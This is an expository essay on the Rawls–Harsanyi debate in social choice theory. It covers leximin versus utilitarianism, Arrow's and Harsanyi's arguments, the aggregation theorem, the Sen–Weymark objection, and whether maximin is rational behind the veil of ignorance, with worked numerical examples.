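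D'Aspremont and Gevers didn't recommend settling the dispute by finding out which comparisons are possible and adopting the matching rule. They thought that once we compare people at all, leximin's apparent advantage of needing less information is an illusion, and the natural assumption is that we can compare both levels and gains.

The economists Robert Deschamps and Louis Gevers examined that case in 1978 and proved a theorem that Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, call "quite remarkable". With at least three people and the other axioms unchanged, even the additional information leaves both sides possible: the rule must either be leximin or always prefer the larger sum, though in the latter case it need not treat equal sums as equally good.

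A further axiom, *continuity*, rules out leximin. It requires that tiny changes in utility never cause a jump in the ranking. Leximin ranks a society with utilities (5, 100) above one with (5, 6), but if we lower the 5 in the first society to 4.999, it ranks that society below the second. The economist Eric Maskin proved in 1978 that if continuity replaces minimal equity, utilitarianism is the only rule that satisfies all the axioms. A follower of Rawls can fairly reply that continuity is not a neutral technical requirement, since giving absolute priority to the worst off has to produce jumps of this kind.

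Whether we have to choose between the two extremes also depends on how much information the utility numbers carry. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, complains that even when levels and gains are both comparable, the possible rules have to ignore a range of distributional issues. Blackorby and Bossert show that if we assume still more, for instance that the unit of utility is not arbitrary, we can use a family of rules between utilitarianism and the difference principle. These rules give extra weight to the worse-off, and we have to choose a number that determines how much. They favour X if the extra weight is small and Y if it is large.

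### Arrow's later view

Arrow discussed these results in *Extended Sympathy and the Possibility of Social Choice* (1977), where he proposed asking whether it is better to be A or B. Answers that everybody agrees on provide level comparisons but no other kind. Arrow saw the irony that his own approach now led to the difference principle, although in terms of utility rather than primary goods.

He wasn't persuaded by the derivation, because he thought the equity axiom comes close to assuming Rawls's principle. Minimal equity looks weaker, but he pointed out that one could just as well start from a "minimal inequity" axiom and derive leximax, a symmetry he credited the philosopher Robert Nozick with stressing. Level comparisons alone give no reason to favour the worst off over the best off.

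His other reservation was about continuity. If everyone except the worst-off person gains and that person loses nothing, leximin counts the change as an improvement. It seemed reasonable to Arrow that it should still count as one if the worst-off person loses a very small amount and the others gain a great deal. Adding this requirement to the axioms for leximin brings back an impossibility. He saw saving for the future as a practical case. We expect later generations to be richer than we are, so a strict maximin policy would have us save nothing for them. Yet most people think some investment is worthwhile if it gives our successors more than it costs us. Arrow concluded that level comparisons are not enough to account for our intuitions about justice.

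He was equally unsure whether we can make these comparisons. If your satisfaction depends on some inner quality that I lack, I can only guess what it is like to have it, and my guess may differ from yours. But the theorems require one agreed ranking of everybody's positions. *Axioms for Social Welfare Orderings* (d'Aspremont 1985) reports a result by the economist Elisha Pazner that if people rank the positions differently and we try to combine their rankings under conditions like Arrow's, the impossibility theorem applies again and one observer's ranking has to prevail. Rawls doubted that people with different ideals would agree on which lives are better, and his doubt is therefore a serious problem for this way of deriving his principle.

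### Can we avoid comparing people?

A rule can escape Arrow's impossibility theorem by comparing people's welfare or by giving up independence of irrelevant alternatives. Baccelli reports that most social choice theorists therefore now reject the old claim that an acceptable rule must compare welfare. He accepts the mathematics but argues that giving up independence introduces comparisons in another way.

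An example by R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, quoted by d'Aspremont, illustrates how this can happen. Two voters disagree over which of two candidates should win. They are also asked to rank 98 others who aren't standing. The first voter places all 98 between the two real candidates, each at a different level. The second sorts everybody into "for" and "against" on a single issue. If we measure the strength of a preference by the number of steps a voter can distinguish, the first voter's preference is 99 steps strong and the second's only one. The first voter's candidate wins because we compared the two voters' feelings by treating everyone's steps as equal, though we have no evidence that the first voter cares more.

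Utilitarians therefore have to answer Arrow's question to Rawls too, and the theorems establish which comparisons each side must defend. But the theorems don't show that anyone who can make a comparison has to act on it. Sen imagines a speaker who on weekdays can only rank people's positions, but at weekends can put numbers on them. Society *x* gives two people 2 and 5, and *y* gives them 0 and 10. On weekdays the speaker recommends *x*. On Saturday the speaker can also compare the sums, 7 for *x* and 10 for *y*, but still recommends *x*, and this is coherent.

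Rawls himself can hardly use the argument from limited information, because he compares shares of goods such as income rather than utility. An official who can find out who has the lowest income can also find out that a policy would give that person $5 and cost somebody else $5,000. Rawls needs a moral reason to disregard the $5,000 loss.

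## Is the difference principle only utilitarianism with unlimited caution?

Rawls might defend the difference principle by appealing to the original position, where people don't know who they will be. They would want some protection against ending up at the bottom, even if those at the top end up with less. Arrow and Harsanyi agree, but they think average utilitarianism already gives people as much protection as they want. Arrow adds that average utilitarianism becomes the difference principle when people's caution has no limit.

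### An equal chance of being anyone

Harsanyi published his first argument in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 1953. He imagines an impartial observer comparing possible societies of *n* people. In each society she has a 1/*n* chance of being each person, with that person's preferences as well as their circumstances. Choosing a society is therefore a gamble. If she is rational in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, she values a gamble at its expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability.

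(1/*n*)*u*₁ + (1/*n*)*u*₂ + … + (1/*n*)*u*ₙ

This is the society's average utility, so she chooses society X (4 and 100) over society Y (5 and 6), as an average utilitarian would.

Rawls describes several people reaching an agreement, whereas Harsanyi has a single observer. Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark (2008), in *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism*, follow the philosopher Brian Barry in thinking this makes no real difference. Rawls's parties all have the same information and the same aims, so whatever persuades one persuades the rest. The more important differences are that Harsanyi's observer uses probabilities, which Rawls does not allow, and considers utility instead of primary goods.

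### Being someone else, tastes included

Harsanyi needs a common scale for different people's utilities, which he gets from the observer's own preferences. As Heath (1988) explains, he requires her to judge every position by the feelings and attitudes of the person in it. Even if she hates boats, she must imagine a fisherman's life with the fisherman's love of the sea. Under this requirement, which Harsanyi later called the principle of acceptance, she would rank the fisherman's prospects exactly as he does if she were certain to be him.

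Harsanyi's observer compares different people's gains by considering gambles over who she will be. Suppose a town can afford either a harbour, which would help a fisherman, or a library, which would help a teacher, and she has an even chance of being either person. If she prefers the harbour, she has judged that the fisherman would gain more from it than the teacher would from the library. Utilitarians need these comparisons of gains, known as unit comparisons, and cannot get them from Arrow's later question of whether it is better to be A or B.

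But another observer might prefer the library. Rawls pointed out in 1971 that choosers with different utility functions would maximise different sums, and Arrow grants the point. Unless all observers agree about what it is like to be each person, Harsanyi has derived a separate utilitarian ranking for each observer. Harsanyi's answer was that such disagreements come from ignorance of what people's satisfaction depends on, and that if two people behave alike in every observable way, we have no reason to suppose a hidden difference between them. This answer is more helpful for people who are alike than for the fisherman and the teacher, who visibly differ.

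### The aggregation theorem

Two years later Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, gave a second argument, which needs no veil of ignorance and no equal chances. It has three premises:

- Each person's preferences between gambles satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory.
- The moral ranking of gambles, which Harsanyi takes to be some actual person's impartial preferences, satisfies them too.
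- If everybody is indifferent between two gambles, the moral ranking treats them as equally good (*Pareto indifference*).

These premises imply that the moral ranking orders societies by a weighted sum of people's vNM utilities. The weights are all positive if we strengthen the third premise so that a gamble ranks higher when it is better for somebody and worse for nobody. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* describes this stronger premise as a form of ethical individualism, because it makes moral evaluation depend only on what is good for individuals.

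An example shows why the premises conflict with the difference principle. Society A gives Ann a utility of 10 and Ben 0, society B gives Ann 0 and Ben 10, and society C gives them 5 each. A coin toss between A and B gives Ann and Ben each an expected utility of 5, so both are indifferent between the toss and C. The third premise then implies that the toss and C are equally good. The second implies that the value of the toss lies halfway between the values of A and B, so the value of C does too, and C cannot be better than both. But the difference principle, applied to utility, ranks C above both, because C's minimum utility is 5 and theirs is 0.

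Anyone who shares that judgement has to give up a premise. Someone who values equality for its own sake has reason to reject the third, since the toss is certain to end in inequality and neither Ann's nor Ben's expectations reflect this. Others reject the second, including the economist Peter Diamond, who thought a fair chance could be worth something in itself. A slight violation of the Pareto condition would not be enough. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that the moral ranking would still come close to a weighted sum. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) extends this line of work to people who decline to rank some of the options.

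The theorem does not determine the weights. If the first person's weight were more than 94 times the second's, Y would rank above X. But each weight is attached to a particular person, whatever position that person occupies. If the two exchanged places, the same weights would favour the better-off one, so unequal weights cannot reproduce the difference principle either.

Harsanyi thought equal weights followed "without any additional ethical postulates" (1955, quoted in *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism*), because an impartial person reasons as if she had an equal chance of being anyone. This argument reintroduces the veil of ignorance. Greaves (2017) otherwise defends Harsanyi in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, but accepts that the theorem by itself establishes only weighted utilitarianism.

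### Arrow's limiting case

Arrow starts from any positive utility function *U* that represents people's preferences between outcomes that involve no risk. Only the order of the numbers matters for such preferences, so we can replace *U* with any increasing function of it. He chooses −*U*^(−*a*), where *a* is a positive number. If *a* is 1, utilities of 1, 2 and 4 become −1, −0.5 and −0.25. The step from 1 to 2 is now worth 0.5 and the step from 2 to 4 only 0.25. Someone who maximises the expected value of these new numbers will turn down many gambles that risk a low outcome for a chance of a high one, and she will turn down more of them as *a* increases.

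Now suppose that this is people's vNM utility and that the chooser has an equal chance of being anyone. She ranks societies by the sum of the terms −*U*^(−*a*). Arrow converts the sum into a more convenient number that gives the same ranking:

*W* = (sum of *U*^(−*a*))^(−1/*a*)

As *a* grows, the term for the smallest utility comes to dominate the sum, and *W* approaches that utility. For our two societies the results are:

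| Caution (*a*) | *W* of X (4, 100) | *W* of Y (5, 6) | Better society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.85 | 2.73 | X |
| 2 | 4.00 | 3.84 | X |
| 3 | 4.00 | 4.29 | Y |
| 10 | 4.00 | 4.93 | Y |
| Without limit | 4 | 5 | Y |

The verdict changes when *a* is about 2.3. If *U* is income in thousands of dollars, a person whose *a* is 3 is cautious enough to give up an even chance of $4,000 or $100,000 for a certain income of about $5,040. I doubt many people would do this, at least if they could live on $4,000.

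Even a very cautious chooser will sometimes disagree with Rawls. When *a* is 10, society X scores 4.00 and a society in which both people have 4.1 scores 3.83, so the chooser prefers X, but the difference principle favours the equal society. We can construct such a case for every finite value of *a*, so nobody who maximises expected utility follows the difference principle in all cases.

Arrow concludes that the difference principle, "far from being opposed to average utilitarianism", is a limiting case of it. He is right mathematically, but the result gives Rawls no utilitarian argument for his principle. Only people with unlimited caution would accept such an argument, and Arrow does not suggest that there are any. Rawls would not want the argument anyway, because the choosers behind his veil of ignorance do not know how averse to risk they are, so they could not know which value of *a*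 to use.

Arrow makes a similar argument against Rawls's complaint that utilitarianism merges everyone's desires into a single system, as if society were one person. He says that any theory of justice that ranks societies by how well individuals do must combine their interests somehow, and that Rawls's theory does too. Both formulas do combine interests, but Rawls's complaint still has some force against Harsanyi's reasoning, in which the observer accepts the risk of a bad life in return for the chance of a good one. Real people get only one of the two lives, and the other person's good fortune does not compensate the one with the bad life.

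### Does caution show what matters to people?

Rawls also objected that average utilitarianism lets people's attitudes to gambling settle questions of justice, and that it assumes choosers who are indifferent to risk. Arrow thinks the second claim is a mistake. Harsanyi's observer is neutral about risks to utility, but the utility numbers already reflect people's caution about money and everything else. Suppose that a person's vNM utility is the square root of his income in thousands. An even chance of 0 or 100 has an expected utility of 5, so he values it the same as a certain income of 25, even though the gamble averages 50. If two such people share an income of 100 equally, their average utility is 7.07, compared with 5 if one of them gets it all. A utilitarian would therefore divide the money equally without giving any special weight to the poorer person.

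Arrow's answer does not refute the first claim, and in a way supports it. If utility includes caution, caution helps decide who gets what. Suppose Ann and Ben can each be in bad, middling or good health, and for both of them bad health has a utility of 0 and good health a utility of 1. Ann will give up middling health for a gamble between good and bad only if her chance of good health is above 80 percent, while Ben will accept any chance above 50 percent.

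| | Bad health | Middling health | Good health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, who is cautious | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Ben, who is bolder | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

Suppose a hospital can treat either Ann or Ben, but not both. If treatment would raise either of them from bad health to middling, a utilitarian treats Ann, because she would gain 0.8 in utility and Ben only 0.5. If it would raise either of them from middling health to good, he treats Ben, who would gain 0.5 to Ann's 0.2. It seems odd that their attitudes to risk should decide which of them the hospital treats.

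Harsanyi holds that people accept or refuse a risk because of what is at stake for them, not because of their nerve, so Ann's refusal is evidence of how much escaping bad health matters to her. That is plausible if, say, middling health is enough for her to keep a job she loves, but much less plausible if middling health means exactly the same to her as to Ben and she is simply more nervous about gambles. Her choices, and therefore her vNM utilities, would be the same in both cases.

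### Sen and Weymark's objection

In 1976 Sen turned this doubt into a general objection, which the economist John Weymark later made precise. The axioms of expected utility theory concern only how a person ranks gambles. If the ranking satisfies them, expected vNM utility represents it, but so does the cube of that number, or any other increasing function of it. The axioms therefore give no reason to think that vNM utility, rather than its cube, measures how well someone's life is going.

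Suppose that a person's welfare is the cube of their vNM utility. One society gives two people welfare of 1 and 27, and another gives them 8 each. Their vNM utilities are then 1 and 3 in the first society and 2 and 2 in the second. Harsanyi's observer adds up the utilities, gets 4 for each society and considers the two equally good. A utilitarian who adds up welfare gets 28 for the first society and 16 for the second, and prefers the first.

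The economist John Roemer gives a more concrete case in the book edited by Fleurbaey and colleagues. Alicia's welfare from a guaranteed sum of money is the square root of that sum. She is usually gloomy, but gambling cheers her up enough that her welfare when she faces a gamble is the square root of the expected winnings. If she cares only about her welfare, she always takes the gamble with the highest expected winnings, so her vNM utility is the amount of money. Bogdan is just like her. An observer who follows Harsanyi and gives their vNM utilities equal weight is indifferent to how they divide $100. A utilitarian who looks at their welfare would give them $50 each, because their average welfare is then 7.07, compared with 5 if one of them has it all.

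Harsanyi could fairly object that Alicia enjoys the gambling itself, and that a theory about how much outcomes matter should leave that pleasure out. But the general objection doesn't depend on Alicia, because Ann's nervousness would support it equally well.

Harsanyi replied impatiently that if Sen agreed that policy should maximise a weighted sum of vNM utilities, refusing to call them welfare was an "elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". Greaves thinks that Harsanyi misunderstood the objection, but that it has less substance than Sen supposed. She compares the word "well-being" with the word "big". The question of whether one cubic box is twice as big as another has no definite answer until we decide whether to measure sides, faces or volume. The early utilitarians likewise talked about amounts of well-being without fixing a scale. Harsanyi was therefore free to fix one, much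 as physicists had to decide what "mass" should mean after relativity. His theorem is then about utilitarianism in a sense as good as any other.

I find this a convincing defence against the charge that he confused two things, but it doesn't show that his scale is the best one for ethics. If we knew that Ann was merely nervous, we would have good reason to want a different scale for deciding who gets treated, even if nobody before 1944 had settled what "well-being" meant.

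Arrow's defence of Harsanyi is simpler. In 1951 he had denied that expected utility had anything to do with welfare, for much the same reason as Sen. He changed his mind because the choice behind the veil is a gamble. To predict that choice we need the function that describes how people choose between gambles, whether or not it also measures their welfare. Sen and Weymark's objection does not affect this argument, since it concerns what to call the observer's ranking and does not change the ranking. The ranking is what matters against Rawls, because an observer who maximises the sum does not follow the difference principle, whatever we call the sum.

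### Could the two scales be the same after all?

In *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) try to answer Sen on his own terms. They suppose that some scale of welfare already exists and that a utilitarian ranks certain outcomes by total welfare. They prove that anyone who obeys the premises of Harsanyi's theorem will evaluate societies by a weighted sum of people's welfare on that same scale.

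The cube example shows roughly why. A utilitarian about welfare ranks both (1, 27) and (27, 1) above (8, 8). If his ranking also satisfies Harsanyi's premises, it must be given by a weighted sum of vNM utilities, which are (1, 3), (3, 1) and (2, 2). That sum puts the first society above the third only if the second person has the larger weight, and the second society above the third only if the first person does. No weights meet both conditions, so for this utilitarian vNM utility cannot be the cube root of welfare. With enough different outcomes to compare, similar reasoning rules out every scale except welfare itself, up to a change of zero and unit.

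The proof won't persuade a follower of Rawls, who doesn't rank outcomes that involve no risk by total welfare. It can also be used to question its own premises. *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) combines Harsanyi's theorem, which uses a scale based on choices between gambles, with a utilitarian theorem for a scale based only on how strongly people prefer one thing to another. When both theorems hold, the two scales coincide. But strength of preference and willingness to gamble are such different ideas that this may mean one of Harsanyi's axioms is too strong. Whether we accept the coincidence or reject an axiom depends on whether we are more confident in his axioms or in the difference between Ann's attitude to risk and how much she needs something.

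Sen also objected to the weights in the aggregation theorem. The unit of Ben's vNM utilities is arbitrary, so we may halve them all, but we then have to double his weight to keep the moral ranking the same. Weights that change with the choice of unit can hardly express how much Ben ought to count. Mongin (1994) proved a version of the theorem that covers many possible sets of utility functions at once, and argued that it answers at least one of Sen's major objections. Charles Blackorby, David Donaldson and Weymark obtained a similar result, with the same weights for every set of utility functions, but only by assuming that people's welfare is measured on the vNM scale and that their gains are comparable. They saw nothing in expected utility theory to justify that assumption, and concluded that Harsanyi's theorem is not a compelling argument for utilitarianism.

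The issue matters in practice because economists often evaluate policies by averaging a population's vNM utilities. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) criticises this practice because it requires comparing the size of different people's gains. It proposes combining people's choices instead of their utilities, so that no common scale is needed.

Another way to fix the scale is to give everybody's worst option a utility of 0 and their best a utility of 1 before adding up. Karni and Weymark (2024) derive this rule, *relative utilitarianism*, by adding to Harsanyi's premises an axiom of impartiality that applies when two people have opposite preferences of equal strength and everyone else is indifferent. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) reaches the same rule from standard axioms about fair bargaining and two weak conditions on how a rational group treats risk.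 If X and Y are the only options, they tie under relative utilitarianism, because each person gets their best option once and their worst once. But if we add a third society that nobody wants, in which both people have 0, X wins by 1.80 to 1.06. The rule also treats the distance between best and worst as equally important for everyone, even if one person's life is at stake and only the other's convenience.

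### Caution about birth and caution about life

Harsanyi's observer faces two kinds of chance. She might be born as the fisherman or as the teacher, and whoever she becomes may then have good or bad luck. Harsanyi treats both kinds in the same way. Grant, Kajii and colleagues (2010), in *Generalized Utilitarianism and Harsanyi's Impartial Observer Theorem*, ask what follows if we distinguish them. They call the first kind "accidents of birth", which are imaginary risks that the observer faces as herself, and the second "life chances", which are real risks that people run.

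With this distinction, axioms like Harsanyi's lead to *generalised utilitarianism*, in which the observer may transform people's expected utilities before adding them up. She can then account for fairness and for differences in how cautious people are. If we also require her to be indifferent about which person faces similar risks, she has less freedom but can still care about fairness. Harsanyi's own utilitarianism follows only if she must be indifferent between the two kinds of lottery.

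This seems the most useful of the later results for Rawls's side. The observer can respect Ann's and Ben's attitudes to the risks in their own lives and still be more cautious than either of them about which life she gets. Arrow's number *a* can then describe her caution about birth, which may well be higher than the caution we observe in people's insurance policies or investments. With an *a* of 3, she would already choose Y over X. But to follow the difference principle in every case, she would need unlimited caution.

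## Is it rational to judge every option by its worst outcome?

Someone with unlimited caution follows the maximin rule, judging every option by its worst possible outcome, however unlikely. Harsanyi argues in his 1975 paper that nobody could live this way. He imagines a New Yorker who is offered a dull, badly paid job in New York and an interesting, well-paid one in Chicago. She can take the Chicago job only if she flies there immediately, and there is a very small chance that the plane will crash. Dying in a crash is worse than having a dull job, so under the maximin rule she should stay in New York.

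According to Harsanyi, anyone who took the maximin principle seriously could never cross a street, because a car might hit them. They could never drive over a bridge, because it might collapse, or get married, because the marriage might be a disaster. He thinks such a person would soon end up in a mental institution.

### The size of the risk

Suppose that death has a utility of −10,000, the dull job 10 and the good job 100. If *p* is the probability of a fatal crash, the expected utility of flying is

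100(1 − *p*) − 10,000*p* = 100 − 10,100*p*

This is more than 10 whenever *p* is below 90/10,100, or about 0.9 percent.

| Risk of a fatal crash | Expected utility of flying | Expected utility of staying | Choice by expected utility | Choice by the maximin rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −405 | 10 | Stay | Stay |
| 1% | −1 | 10 | Stay | Stay |
| 0.5% | 49.5 | 10 | Fly | Stay |
| 1 in a million | 99.99 | 10 | Fly | Stay |
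| None | 100 | 10 | Fly | Fly |

Real flights are far below the threshold, since an airline that killed one passenger in 200 would not stay in business. Even if death were a hundred times worse, with a utility of −1,000,000, flying would have the higher expected utility as long as the risk of dying was below about 1 in 11,000.

The example leaves out the risk of dying in New York. If we include the chance that a taxi runs her over on the way to the dull job, the worst outcome of both options is death, and the maximin rule can't choose between them. This hardly helps the rule, which would no longer forbid ordinary activities but would give no guidance about most of them.

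Harsanyi argues that the maximin rule goes wrong by violating *continuity*, one of the axioms behind expected utility. This axiom concerns small changes in probability, unlike the axiom of the same name that rules out leximin, which concerns small changes in people's utilities. As Kurtulmus (2012) states it in *Uncertainty behind the Veil of Ignorance*, if outcome A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C, with a nonzero chance of each, is better than having B for certain. In Harsanyi's example, then, some risk of a crash must be small enough to be worth taking for the Chicago job. Maximin allows the flight if there is no risk but forbids it if the risk is one in a billion, so the choice changes abruptly when the probability has hardly changed. Harsanyi thinks it extremely irrational to let very unlikely misfortunes determine everything we do.

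### When Rawls would use the rule

Rawls had already agreed about ordinary life. In *A Theory of Justice* he considers a choice between an option that pays either 0 or *n* and one that pays either 1/*n* or 1. If *n* is 1,000, the maximin rule gives up a chance of 1,000 in order to be sure of 0.001. Rawls says that as *n* grows, there must come a point where following the rule is irrational. He recommends it only for situations with three features, which he takes from the economist William Fellner:

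- The chooser has good reason to distrust any estimate of the probabilities.
- She cares very little about anything above the minimum that the rule guarantees her.
- The other options have outcomes that she could hardly accept.

Harsanyi's job offer has only the third feature, a possible outcome that is unacceptable. The New Yorker can estimate the risk of a crash from airlines' accident records, and she cares a great deal about the difference between a dull job and an excellent one. Crossing the street also has only the third feature. These examples refute maximin as a general theory of rational choice, but Rawls never proposed it as one.

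Rawls still has to show that the original position has all three features. He argues that his two principles guarantee everyone the basic liberties and a decent share of other goods, which people would find satisfactory. Utilitarianism might in some circumstances permit serfdom or other serious violations of liberty for the sake of greater total utility.

If this is right, however, a chooser who maximises expected utility would usually be just as cautious. Suppose the guaranteed minimum has a utility of 95, the best life 100 and the unacceptable one 0. She will take a gamble between the best and the unacceptable only if her chance of the best is above 95 percent. Rawls acknowledges in his *Restatement* that maximin and expected utility agree if the value of primary goods rises steeply up to the guaranteed minimum and hardly at all beyond it. Kurtulmus observes that simply giving the choosers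 such a scale of values would make the original position redundant.

The word "satisfactory" raises another difficulty. People who care little about gains above a satisfactory minimum have little reason to insist on the highest possible minimum. A society that guaranteed slightly less, but still enough, and gave everyone else much more should suit them at least as well. Alexander Kaufman (2013), in *A Satisfactory Minimum Conception of Justice*, defends Rawls's argument against critics who find the minimum too imprecise. But the more precise the minimum is, the more easily a utilitarian could adopt it and maximise average utility above it.

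In the *Restatement*, Rawls first compares his principles with unrestricted utilitarianism, using the three conditions for the maximin rule mainly to support the basic liberties. He then compares his principles with a mixed view that has the same liberties and opportunities and a guaranteed minimum, but otherwise maximises average utility. He doesn't rely on the maximin rule in this second comparison. Since the mixed view differs from his own only in replacing the difference principle, the rule gives that principle little support.

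The reasons Rawls gave in 1974, which don't depend on the maximin rule, support the difference principle better. One concerns what he calls the strains of commitment. People in the original position must keep their agreement whatever place they turn out to have, so they shouldn't agree to anything they might be unable to bear. Utilitarianism can require those with the worst prospects to accept even worse ones, for their whole lives, because others will gain more. Under the difference principle, the better-off must give up some advantages, but they remain better off than the people they give them up for. Another reason is that citizens have to check in public whether their institutions are just, and it is easier to identify the worst-off group than to measure everybody's utility.

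The street-crossing example does not count against either reason. Daskal (2015) points out in *Original Position Models, Trade-offs and Continuity* that Rawls later admitted he was partly to blame for the impression that he derived the difference principle from the maximin rule. Harsanyi was attacking an argument that people attributed to Rawls partly because of how Rawls wrote his book.

### Can a chooser do without probabilities?

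The first of Rawls's three conditions led to the longest dispute. Since the economist Frank Knight, many writers have distinguished *risk*, where we know the probabilities (as in roulette), from *uncertainty*, where we don't. Rawls thinks people choosing principles of justice face uncertainty.

Harsanyi argues that a rational person cannot avoid using probabilities. He was a Bayesian, and Bayesian decision theory treats a probability as a measure of how strongly someone expects an event, so people can have one even without statistics. In his example, someone says she has no idea whether the Democrat or the Republican will win an election. We offer her a choice between a ticket that pays $100 if the Democrat wins and one that pays $100 if the Republican does. If she takes the first, she is treating the Democrat as at least as likely to win, and if she doesn't mind which ticket she gets, she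 is treating the two candidates as equally likely to win.

We can find a more exact number by changing the prizes. If she would exchange her ticket on the Democrat for one that pays $150 on the Republican, but not for one that pays $140, her choices imply that she gives the Democrat a 58 to 60 percent chance, assuming each extra dollar is worth the same to her. Harsanyi applies the same reasoning to the original position. A person who judges each society by its lowest place is acting as though she were nearly certain to end up there, and he sees no reason for her to expect that in a country of millions.

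The bet is less conclusive than it looks, because some people's choices fit no probabilities. In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described two urns of 100 balls. The first contains 50 red and 50 black, and nobody knows the mixture in the second. Many people would rather bet on the first urn whether the winning colour is red or black. If their choices revealed probabilities, they would have to think that red and black each had less than a 50 percent chance in the second urn, although the two chances must add up to 100 percent. Economists call this dislike of unknown odds *ambiguity aversion*. Harsanyi can reply that such people are irrational because they break the axioms of expected utility, but then his argument depends on those axioms and doesn't show that everyone uses probabilities whether they want to or not.

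Even if the choosers have no probabilities, they need not use the maximin rule. *The Harsanyi-Rawls debate* contrasts it with the much older *principle of insufficient reason*, associated with the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, which treats possibilities as equally likely if we have no reason to think otherwise. *Original position arguments* adds a lexical variant, which compares the second-worst positions if the worst ones tie, and reports that the philosophers Derek Parfit and Philippe Van Parijs thought Rawls's reasoning supported this variant better than the maximin rule. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* maintains, against a common view in economics, that uncertainty without probabilities is real, but finds serious problems with using the maximin rule even then. In *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, Stewart proves that certain precise versions of the precautionary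 principle, a related rule for avoiding bad outcomes, conflict with other criteria of rational choice even under deep uncertainty.

Laplace's principle also has a familiar weakness, because its answer depends on how we divide up the possibilities. In a society where 1 person in 100 is a serf and the others are free, someone who counts the two social positions gives herself a 50 percent chance of serfdom, while someone who counts people gives herself a 1 percent chance. Harsanyi's observer counts people, which is clearly the better method if everyone is to matter equally, but she can use it only if she knows how many serfs there would be.

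### Should the veil hide the odds?

Rawls says that people in the original position have no evidence from which to estimate their chances of ending up in any given position, because they don't know how rich their society is, how far it has developed or how large its classes are. He also thinks that they will have to justify their choice to others, especially their descendants, whose prospects it will affect, and that a guess based on the principle of insufficient reason would be a poor justification for such an important decision.

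Kurtulmus cites Thomas Nagel and Parfit, who object that Rawls himself has created this ignorance of the odds. The veil is supposed to make people impartial, but Parfit writes that being told we had an equal chance of being anyone "would make us just as impartial", since we couldn't favour ourselves. Rawls therefore needs another reason for hiding the odds, and his critics suspect that he hides them because he wants people behind the veil to choose the difference principle.

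Whether the difference principle seems reasonable can depend heavily on how many people are in the worst-off group. Suppose that in society A, one group has 10 units of primary goods and the other has 40, while in B everyone has 11. Under the difference principle, B is better. If the poorer group in A contains 60 percent of the population, many people would agree. If it contains one person in a million, B seems to sacrifice too much, since almost everyone gives up 29 units to insure against a tiny chance of having one unit less.

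The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that choosers behind the veil of ignorance should know what share of people belongs to each class, if that information exists. In a passage quoted in Weithman's *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance* (2025), she imagines that we discover laws of human behaviour showing that a certain type of society always puts 60 percent of people in the upper class and 20 percent in each of the other two. Knowing this would not tempt anyone to favour themselves, since they still wouldn't know their own class. If class sizes have no moral importance, Buchak says, we should let the choosers know them and adopt a rule of choice that doesn't depend on them.

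In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*, Buchak (2023) bases caution on *risk-avoidance* instead of ambiguity aversion. Risk-avoidance means giving extra weight to worse outcomes even when we know exactly how likely they are. A risk-avoidant person can know that she has a 1 percent chance of being a serf and still give that possibility more than 1 percent of the weight in her decision. Buchak thinks this is the better foundation for the difference principle because it makes caution a response to how bad the worst lives are, which is what should matter to the principle's supporters. The caution would therefore not disappear if someone produced reliable statistics. But only the most extreme risk-avoidance ignores everything except the worst outcome, and Buchak's own rule is more moderate.

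Weithman replies on Rawls's behalf that the information is probably unavailable. To predict the class structure under average utilitarianism, the choosers would have to know what wages would attract enough doctors, teachers and firefighters. That depends on how much workers value leisure, what their neighbours earn and how prone they are to envy. Even if there were laws connecting principles with class sizes, they would hold only under particular technological, economic and cultural conditions. Weithman doubts that first principles of justice should depend on such conditions. He thinks the original position has to express moral ideals more demanding than impartiality.

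His first reply is plausible about real economies, but it can't settle a case like A and B, where we stipulate the sizes. A defender of the difference principle has to say that B is better even if only one person in a million would be poor in A. The defender might say that this person can reasonably object to A, however many people gain from her position. That would be a moral reason to ignore the odds, even if everyone knew them.

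### Losses that no gain can outweigh

A follower of Rawls could also accept that everyone has an equal chance of being anyone but reject the continuity axiom. Daskal thinks this is the natural response to Harsanyi and that the axiom is central to the disagreement between Rawls and Harsanyi.

Continuity implies that if $1,000 is better than $10, and $10 is better than being killed, there is some risk of death that we should accept to get $1,000 instead of $10. Many people find this repellent. The economist David Kreps answers by describing the choice differently. You can have $10 now, or drive five miles to collect an envelope containing $1,000. Most people would make the drive, even though it slightly increases their chance of dying.

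Kurtulmus replies that the drive shows at most that it is rational to take the risk, not that it would be irrational to refuse. Kurtulmus also argues that we accept everyday risks because we couldn't lead a decent life without them. Someone who never left the house would have no job, no friends and little else worth protecting. If we already had everything a good life requires, it would be more reasonable to forgo some extra income than to take any risk of losing what we had.

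This suits the original position better than it suits Harsanyi's examples, because people in the original position choose between whole lives. Kurtulmus suggests that a life with worthwhile plans and deep relationships may be so much better than a life without them that no additional wealth justifies any risk of the worse life. The New Yorker can refuse to gamble a decent life for more wealth and still fly to Chicago, because a decent life includes ordinary risks like that flight.

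Daskal is sceptical about such absolute barriers. He considers someone whose headache pill carries a risk of interfering with her life's main project. A substantial risk will stop her from taking it. But he thinks it makes sense to take the pill once the risk is small enough, and people who use ordinary painkillers seem to agree.

He also argues that rejecting continuity would not save the difference principle. An example shows the difficulty. Suppose that a decent life requires 10 units of primary goods, that no gain outweighs a risk of falling below this level, and that a chooser has an equal chance of being either person in each society:

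| | Worse-off person | Better-off person | Average | Who would choose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society P | 12 | 14 | 13 | A follower of the difference principle |
| Society Q | 11 | 40 | 25.5 | A chooser who refuses any risk of falling below 10 |
| Society R | 8 | 500 | 254 | A chooser who maximises the average |

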